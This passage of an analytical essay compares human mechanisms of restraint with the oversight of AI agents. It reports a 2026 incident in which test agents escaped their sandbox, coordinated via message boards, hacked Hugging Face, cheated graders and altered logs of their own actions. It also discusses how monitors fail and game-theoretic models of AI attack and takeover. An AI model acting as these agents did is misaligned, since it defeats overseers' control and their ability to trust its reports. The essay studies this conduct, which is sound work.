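| Internalised restraint | Nothing | None | Holds, if the restraint is real |

Some of these mechanisms make the strong party act with more restraint than it otherwise would, while others only reveal restraint that is already there. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a banknote on the floor may learn whether a new assistant is honest, but this test doesn't make the assistant honest.

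### Direct punishment

Most societies that anthropologists have described seem to punish at least some offences. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield and colleagues checked one ethnography for each of 131 societies for penalties against adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and offences involving food or religion. They found physical punishment in 38 percent of the books, fines and other material penalties in 35 percent, execution in 34 percent and damage to reputation in 25 percent. About a third of the books mentioned none of these, but those societies may still have had punishments, because ethnographers rarely report that a penalty doesn't exist. Ethnographers can also easily miss gossip, so the figure for reputation is probably too low.

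Reputational penalties were more common in societies where people were equal and stored no food, although the researchers had expected reputation to matter most in societies with ranks and stored food. This may be because people who share food every day have more to lose from a bad name. Execution was moderately associated with social ranks. The survey didn't record whether offenders were stronger or weaker than those who punished them, so some of these executions may show the strong controlling the weak.

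Communities can punish people without a state. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (Khan, 2026) describes research on the Turkana, East African herders without a central government, whose warriors sometimes desert during raids. The community punished at least one person after 47 percent of the raids in which someone deserted. In serious cases, men of the deserter's own age group tied him to a tree and beat him. This depends on rough parity, because no one man is strong enough to resist his whole age group.

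### Force in the background

Regulators and courts often secure compliance without using their strongest powers. *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018) recommends that they normally start with conversation, even for serious crimes, and move to harsher measures only when milder ones fail. One of the milder measures is restorative justice, in which an offender meets the people he has harmed to discuss how he can repair the damage. Braithwaite supports it but admits that most offenders would rather forget the whole thing if they had that choice. They come because the alternative is worse, so an offender who had nothing to fear from the courts could stay at home.

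Ranchers in Shasta County, California, seemed to need the courts even less. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied what happened when their cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land. The law made the rancher liable for the damage in some parts of the county and generally not in others. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that such rules won't change how people use their land if bargaining is easy, because neighbours can pay each other to reach the most efficient arrangement. The rules did make little difference in Shasta County, but only because people ignored them. They thought a good neighbour should control his cattle, whatever the law said. Caplan (1992), reviewing Ellickson's later book *Order Without Law*, says people ignored the rules because most find it too much trouble to learn the law.

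Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. If a rancher repeatedly let his cattle stray, they gossiped about him, and if that failed they might threaten to harm the animals. The victims therefore still had some force of their own to use. In *Order Without Law*, Ellickson expected such norms to work in close-knit groups, where informal power is widely spread and news travels easily. These conditions resemble rough parity of power with a small information gap. One large rancher largely ignored gossip about him, and in 1973 his neighbours got the county to change the law in that area.

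A *bond* is money or property that someone hands over in advance and loses if he breaks his word. Suppose a tenant could gain 60 by stripping a flat of its fittings, and the landlord holds a deposit of 100. The tenant won't strip the flat if he is sure to lose the deposit. But if he has an even chance of getting it back by force, his expected loss is only 50, so stripping the flat pays. Bonds are useful with people who would be hard to punish later, because nobody has to find them and make them pay. But someone must still be able to keep the bond from them if they try to take it back.

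Hostages work in the same way, and they can fail to guarantee a promise even when they are held securely. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, won his freedom by promising to give up Burgundy, and sent his two eldest sons to Spain as hostages. Once home, he kept Burgundy. Charles held the boys in harsh conditions until France paid a huge ransom in 1530, but he didn't kill them, and Francis may have guessed that he wouldn't. Under the enforcement condition, the holder of a hostage, like anyone who punishes, has to be willing to carry out the threat.

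Divided control also depends on custody. Two officers must turn their keys together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against an officer who loses his mind, as long as he can't force his colleague to help. It works without the threat of punishment, but the locks and guards have to be strong enough to stop him.

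### Refusing to deal

People can also restrain someone by refusing to deal with him. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have stolen them. The economist Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest because the traders formed a coalition whose members wouldn't hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

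Suppose an agent earns 4 a year more by working for these traders than he could elsewhere, and could steal goods worth 10. If he values 1 unit of next year's income at 0.8 today, losing the work forever would cost him 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16, so he has no reason to steal. But if only the merchant he cheated dismisses him and another hires him the next day, he loses nothing. The threat of exclusion also fails if he could earn more elsewhere, so that working for the traders brings him only 2 a year extra. Exclusion then costs him 8, which is less than the 10 he gains by stealing.

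Greif's evidence included Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom other traders accused of embezzlement in about 1055. He complained in a letter that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped dealing with him. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, re-examined the documents and concluded that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed. They say the traders used the courts to enforce their agreements, though they accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates that helped keep people honest. Greif's reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), used counts from the surviving documents to argue that courts played only a marginal part in long-distance trade, and that many of the legal cases his critics cited had nothing to do with that trade.

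Counting documents can't fully settle this. Merchants who rarely went to court may not have needed it, or they may have behaved well because they knew their partners could sue. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders, like Braithwaite's offenders, cooperated under a background threat of force. Even if Greif is right, no agent was stronger than the merchants combined, so none could sail into a port and seize the cargoes they refused to send him.

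Refusing someone what they want puts pressure on them only if they can't seize it. Lenders, for example, can pressure a king by refusing him loans only if he can't take their money by force. A bad reputation hurts only someone who still needs partners, as Myerson's leader needed his captains. Reputation also requires observers whom the strong party can't bribe or silence.

Refusal is more effective when force can't produce what is being withheld. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that masters could make slaves dig or carry by beating them, but that beatings got poor results when the work needed care, because a frightened or resentful craftsman can do a lot of damage that is hard to trace. Masters relied more on rewards for such work, and many skilled slaves in ancient Rome were able to buy their freedom. Being able to withhold careful work gained some slaves better treatment,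 even though the law treated them as property. But it didn't keep them out of slavery, it didn't help those who worked in the fields, and it would have lost its value if the master had found a machine to do the job.

### Obeying without a threat

Most people obey most laws when no police officer is near. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, attributes much of this to *legitimacy*, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that one has a duty to obey them. He says authorities gain it mainly by using fair procedures, which include listening to people, applying rules consistently and treating everyone with respect. Threats can get immediate obedience, but they don't build legitimacy, so an authority that relies on them has to keep making them.

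Much of the evidence comes from surveys. In the 1980s Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their belief in that legitimacy mattered more than the punishment they expected. Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (*What Deters Crime?*, 2016) asked 1,100 people in five countries how likely they were to commit seven minor offences, such as speeding, bribing a police officer or cheating on their taxes. The guilt they expected to feel predicted their answers about 4.4 times as strongly as the legal penalties they expected. Legal penalties had more effect on people who expected to feel little guilt.

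But surveys like these can't show that guilt or legitimacy causes obedience. People who often speed may stop feeling guilty about it, and people who want to look good may exaggerate both their guilt and their honesty. Mann and colleagues also found that people who thought their friends would find out about an offence were *more* likely to say they would commit it. They suggest that where an offence is common, people are more likely both to commit it and to know about each other's offences, so the link need not mean that being found out encourages crime. A similar hidden factor could explain part of the link between guilt and obedience.

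Experiments have helped only a little. Tyler describes a trial in which police trained in fair procedures patrolled high-crime areas, and says that crime fell and legitimacy rose. In their 2022 paper on the trial, David Weisburd and colleagues compared these areas with others where officers patrolled without the training. Recorded crime was 14 percent lower in the areas with trained officers, and residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people. But they didn't consider the police significantly more legitimate, so it isn't clear that legitimacy caused the fall in crime. Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the field in 2017 and concluded that nobody had yet established that fairer treatment makes people obey the law.

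There is better evidence that threats can weaken restraint. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. A larger fine might have worked, but a sanction too small to deter anyone can leave an overseer worse off than no sanction if it replaces restraint.

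Everyone in these surveys lived under police and courts that could punish them. Economists have come closer to testing restraint without enforcement in the *dictator game*, in which one player divides money with a stranger who can't refuse or retaliate. Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred such studies in 2011. On average, dictators gave away 28 percent of the money, though more than a third gave nothing. Many people therefore hold back even when they know they have complete power over someone.

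However, their generosity depends a lot on the choices they have. In an experiment by John List (2007), about 70 percent of dictators gave the other player something, but only about 10 percent did when the rules also let them take up to 5 dollars from the other player. The sums were small and the players knew a researcher would see the results, so these games may overstate how generous people would be in private with a fortune at stake.

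### Trust between an infant and a parent

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) uses infants as its central example of trust between unequals. An infant can't leave its caregivers, punish them, bargain with them or complain to anyone else. Baier thought philosophers had paid too much attention to contracts, which suit adults with roughly equal power to enforce them, and too little to children, servants, and wives without property of their own.

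She defines trust as accepting that someone could harm you while not expecting them to want to. Merely relying on someone is different. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular walks, and if he had slept late, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Shoppers may rely on a poisoner's fear of security guards without trusting the poisoner. Trust also leaves the other person some discretion. A householder can't list everything a plumber must not do to her drains, so she has to count on his skill and lack of ill will.

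Baier argues that some trust must be innate, since a newborn that refused all food from others would die. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) returned to whether a newborn's acceptance of another's power is simple enough to count as trust. An infant accepts milk from a cruel parent as readily as from a kind one. If this acceptance is trust, it shows that trust can exist without enforcement, but not that the parent deserves it.

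Baier thinks such trust is warranted because the two sides care about the same good. A parent who loves a child would hurt herself by harming it. Pride in the family name can have a similar effect. The hope of being looked after in old age can't be the whole explanation, because parents don't think they owe less to a child who will die within ten years.

A parent's power over a child isn't quite complete, since relatives, neighbours and the police may step in, but that doesn't fully explain why most children are safe with their parents. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that young children in Canada were many times more likely to be killed by a stepparent than by a genetic parent. Nearly all stepparents are harmless, and researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from other problems in such families. But stepparents have about as much power over a small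 child as genetic parents do and face the same laws, so the difference must come mostly from motives or circumstances.

Baier also proposes testing whether a trusting relationship is morally decent by asking if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. A husband might trust his wife with their children only because she would be destitute if she left him. If she realises this, she has a reason to hide things from him and build up some power of her own. If he relies instead on her love for the children, finding out won't make her love them less. Baier allows exceptions. For example, everyone knows that the police rely partly on people's fear, and this doesn't make people less law-abiding.

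The test is more about decency than safety, and a relationship based on fear can last for decades. But the test also identifies arrangements that are likely to break down when power shifts. A party that cooperates only out of fear loses its reason to cooperate once the threat is gone, whereas a shared concern needn't change with the balance of power.

Enforcement also depends on trust. *Baier's Hume*, a study of Baier's philosophy, explains that anyone who wants sanctions must trust some people with great coercive power over others. Hobbes's subjects had to trust their sovereign in this way. If a second enforcer is added to watch the first, people must trust the second as well, unless the two can check each other.

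### Telling restraint from fear

Internalised restraint is the source of trust least affected by a power gap, but also the hardest to observe, because fear produces the same behaviour. Suppose half of a shop's cashiers would never steal, and the other half sometimes would if they thought it was safe. With a camera over every till, nobody steals. After a year, every cashier has a perfect record, and the manager still has only a 50 percent chance of picking an honest one.

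She could instead secretly arrange 20 chances to steal that look safe. An honest cashier passes all 20, and a dishonest one does so with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The chance that a cashier who passes is honest is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 89%.

The camera makes people behave well whether or not they are honest, so it doesn't show who is. The secret tests do show this, but they don't improve anyone's behaviour. Other mechanisms do some of both. Choosing partners by their records gives everyone a reason to behave well, and Khan points out that a promise or contract also helps people find others who want to cooperate. Someone who offers a large bond gives others a way to punish him if he cheats, and also shows that he probably doesn't plan to.

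Secret tests have two weaknesses. A cashier who suspects a test will behave as if he were being watched. And someone who would ignore 20 dollars may still take a million, which no shopkeeper can afford to risk on a test. The second weakness usually applies to powerful parties, because their greatest temptation may come only once, when nobody can stop them. The loyalty of a professional army is hard to judge for the same reason. A president who obeyed the law while the legislature could remove him has given little evidence of what he would do if it couldn't.

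## AI systems measured against their overseers in 2026

AI companies test their models a little like the manager who gave her cashiers chances to steal, but the tests can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of AI *agents*, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigations that followed show in unusual detail how AI systems compare with their overseers in speed, number and information, though capability is harder to compare.

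### Measuring capability

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes. METR estimated a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. But it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

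Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's horizon therefore depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

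People disagree about how fast AI capabilities are growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a METR investigation at the AI developer Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter.

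Naam may well be right about messy research projects, but a model doesn't have to match its overseers at everything to get past them. Time horizons also compare a model with one skilled person, so even a very long horizon wouldn't mean it could defeat an enforcing coalition.

### Six weeks of warnings

The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the second.

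| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of an internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, made repairs and resumed testing |
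| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not notice at the time |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 |
| July 16–19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on July 19 |
| July 20–21 | Lost access as staff closed the tests | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

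Hugging Face reported a break-in to its systems to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were probably behind it. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines.

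Speed explains only part of this delay. A security tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Oversight lag has four stages, and in June the failure came at the decision stage, after detection had worked, so a faster alarm wouldn't have helped unless somebody had been willing to stop the test.

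### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the main message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These totals cover several days, so they don't measure how many agents were running at once. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

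Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, occasionally under pressure from an agent acting as a recruiter. Agents willing to take that risk would undermine Kleiman's fixed order of punishment, although these agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

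OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and some of the tasks were impossible. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a large group of agents can do than of how often ordinary agents would do it.

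### What the overseers could see

Overseers can often read an AI agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. This gives them an advantage that Congress never had over J. Edgar Hoover. The agents in July wrote openly about cheating in this text.

Wijk and colleagues, a team of three investigators, had far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each transcript had been only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read each one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

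Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to falsify records because they expected an automated marker to fail them if it detected their cheating. OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The prospect of a penalty led the agents to look for ways to hide the cheating but didn't prevent it, which is a danger whenever an agent can influence the evidence against it.

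A second information gap separates AI companies from everyone outside them. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed with them on seven questions to answer, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they admit that some of their decisions reflected a worry that companies might not invite outsiders in again. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June evaluation, and Anthropic redacted some key findings from the November investigation.

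The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine how training led to such behaviour, an investigation that could take months. State investigators may already know more than the public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, says California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had made only 27 of them public.

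### Who answers for the agents

Governments have directed their sanctions at the company because they have no obvious way to punish the agents. A court can't fine a model, for example. Veitch (2025) points out in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI systems are not legal persons, and argues that sanctions neither motivate nor affect them. That argument is too strong, because the July agents did respond to the prospect of a failing mark.

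Officials began acting within weeks:

- **August 24:** Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states also jointly demanded information, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records.
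- **September:** Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.
- **September 29:** A public interest law group sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.
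- **November 16:** California sued OpenAI for endangering the public. In Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), a spokesman for the company replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

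Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is seeking 2,500 dollars per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation, the penalty would be 1.75 million dollars. Wijk and colleagues used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing just to investigate the attack. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them securely, which could matter much more than the money.

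The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to impose larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of this attack.

Rough parity still holds comfortably between a state and an AI company. Courts can reach OpenAI's staff, offices and bank accounts, and the company has no army. Veitch warns that enforcement is harder because large technology companies can move between jurisdictions and governments increasingly depend on them. But officials still seem willing to act, given the number of investigations.

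A sanction on the company restrains its agents only if the company can control them. Knight Capital had no way to stop its accident in time, but OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on June 27. The prospect of a large penalty might make the next person on call more cautious, but it would do less to stop an intrusion that nobody at the company had noticed.

Companies have also restrained themselves. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. In September it paused training of its latest models after other agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. A voluntary pause can take effect faster than a lawsuit, but the company can also decide when to end it.

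### Using AI to oversee AI

In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, security expert Bruce Schneier argues that many companies ignore regulations because governments lack the time, money and will to enforce them. AI could watch cameras in every slaughterhouse or check every tax return. Used this way, it would narrow the gaps in speed and number between regulators and those they oversee, and make regulators harder to overwhelm.

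OpenAI now uses AI to read its agents' chains of thought during testing and training. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and are supposed to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement afterwards, and people had also received an alert in June.

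Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day, of which 100 seriously break the rules. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. If a person needs 30 minutes to check each alarm, the company needs about 68 people working eight-hour shifts. It would need far more to read all 100,000 transcripts.

The monitor would still miss ten violators. A second monitor with the same accuracy would miss only one of those ten if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but a copy of the first might miss all ten.

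Wijk and colleagues delegated most of their reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an attacker had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the act.

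The investigators noticed no lies but said they couldn't rule them out, since the same model had just cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity. They also said the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI, so they had to either rely on an overseer they couldn't fully trust or leave most of the record unread.

AI monitors can match other AI systems in speed and number, but this does not restore rough parity between AI systems and people. People still have to know whether the monitors are on their side, as citizens do with their police. They can plant known violations to see whether a monitor reports them, use models from different developers, and check some of the work by hand. But a capable monitor might recognise a planted case.

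### What people could still stop

In July, AI agents were faster and more numerous than the people responsible for them, and had information about their own conduct that those people lacked. But people could still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI ended the tests even though agents had gained administrator-level control of some of its cloud infrastructure. The agents were trying to find a general way to cheat the marker, but they didn't find one during the period the investigators studied.

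This is good evidence about agents that run on their developer's computers and are trying to pass a test. The agents needed machines that OpenAI could turn off, much as Hart's strongest man has to sleep. The incident doesn't show whether people could stop agents that had copied themselves to computers elsewhere or were trying to avoid being shut down. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one.

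OpenAI had full control of the machines, but it didn't find and shut down the last version of the research model until July 29, nine days after discovering the link to Hugging Face. Only a few of its staff used that model, so the company lost far less by shutting it down than it would have by withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks relied on.

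## Whether law and trade could restrain an AI stronger than people

In July, people could still shut down OpenAI's agents. If an AI system could prevent a shutdown, people would have to give it some other reason to leave them alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving such a system legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. The proposal is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether an AI can feel anything.

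Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals people don't want, and that can anticipate what people will do. They divide these systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system is very roughly as capable as people, so it has some chance of escaping control but could lose everything in a fight. Salib and Goldstein think giving a system rights would make a real difference only if it has moderate power.

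### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by shutting down or retraining a system that spends computing power on its own goals, and the police and courts would side with the company. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and an AI. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

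| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It therefore attacks no matter what it expects people to do, and people reason the same way. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

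The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game, but they consider conflict the default. This default seems too pessimistic for an AI whose goals mostly match its owner's. Such an AI could expect its owner to keep it running, and it would lose that by rebelling.

### Why threats and bare promises fail

Threatening the AI with punishment adds little if it already expects people to shut it down. In the deterrence condition, a sanction is only the loss beyond what the agent would suffer anyway, so an AI that expects to be deleted whether it obeys or attacks faces no additional loss for attacking.

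People could instead promise not to delete the AI, while still making it spend nearly all its time on their work. Salib and Goldstein model this promise as a transfer of 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys. The AI then obeys, because it gets 1,500 for obeying and would get only 1,000 for attacking. People go on exploiting it, because they get 3,500 that way and would get only 3,000 for leaving it alone. This peace is oddly fragile, because if people took pity on the AI and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

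The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must receive at least 1,000, and people must keep at least 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both.

The AI also has little reason to believe the promise. Everything it gains from the right is a loss to people, who would benefit from withdrawing the right as soon as they safely could. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have even more reason to attack while they can still win.

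### How small contracts could keep the peace

A contract not to go to war would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary bargains instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. If the AI can't sue, the buyer does best by taking the vaccine and withholding the computing time, so the AI never starts work. With a right to sue, the buyer no longer gains by withholding it.

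In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue people who damage it, or they could threaten to damage it unless it accepted bad terms. Corporations already have all these rights. These rights would also make punishment possible, because an AI with money and customers can lose them. Salib and Goldstein would set fines according to how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone.

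The paper ignores discounting and says that including it would generally just mean that peace needs more exchanges. But this holds only if both sides are patient enough. If each side values 1 unit from the next exchange at 0.999 today, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed for peace. At 0.9995, the series is worth 6,000 and peace is the better choice. Real exchanges might be large or frequent enough to make up for impatience, but the model can't show that they would be.

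A more serious problem is that the model treats trade as an endless stream of income but conquest as a one-time gain. An AI that seized the world's power stations and chip factories could keep using them. It would lose only what the war destroyed and any future wealth that required people. The argument therefore depends on how much a war would destroy and how long people would stay useful.

Even if both sides would gain more from peace, war remains a second stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 percent is enough. Much like an officer deciding whether to join a coup, the AI has to choose based on what it expects others to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore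 want people to grant AIs rights early, while people could still take an AI's work without paying for it, because giving up that option would show that they intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these studies were human, and neither could copy itself to replace the other's workers.

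### What a war leaves to bargain over

Salib and Goldstein also use a standard example from the theory of war. Two sides dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of them, and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40 on average from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 40. The set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is called the *bargaining range*, and its size equals the 20 units that war would destroy.

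The same calculation works when one side is much stronger.

| AI's chance of winning | Units destroyed | AI expects from war | People expect from war | People's share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 95% | 20 | 76 | 4 | 4 to 24 |
| 95% | 1 | 94.05 | 4.95 | 4.95 to 5.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The range of deals both sides would prefer to war is always as large as what war would destroy, however uneven the sides are. Peace is therefore still possible when the AI is far stronger, but the terms would favor the AI. An AI with a 95 percent chance of winning would want at least 76 of the 100 units. Since people now own nearly everything, they might have to hand over most of what they have to avoid a war. If the AI were certain to win, they could keep at most the amount a war would destroy, which for Hume's weaker creatures was nothing.

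People could improve their terms by making war less attractive to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. If such a system raised the destruction to 40 units, people could keep up to 43 units against an AI with a 95 percent chance of winning. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, and a false alarm could set it off.

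### Fighting now for fear of being weaker later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses. One answer is that they misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which a side that will soon be stronger can't bind itself not to exploit its strength later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when both sides know each other's strength.

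Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units of output a year for ten years. If they fought a war this year, each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning, but from next year the AI's chance would be 95 percent. A war ends immediately, destroys 20 percent of output in every remaining year and gives the winner the rest. Neither side discounts the future, and each breaks any promise as soon as it would gain by doing so.

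If people attack this year, they have an even chance of getting 80 a year for ten years, which is worth 400. If they wait, the AI could give them all 100 units this year. But from next year it could expect 76 a year by fighting, so it would leave them at most 24 a year. Nine years of 24 come to 216, so waiting is worth at most 316. People therefore attack now, although an equal split for ten years would have given each side 500.

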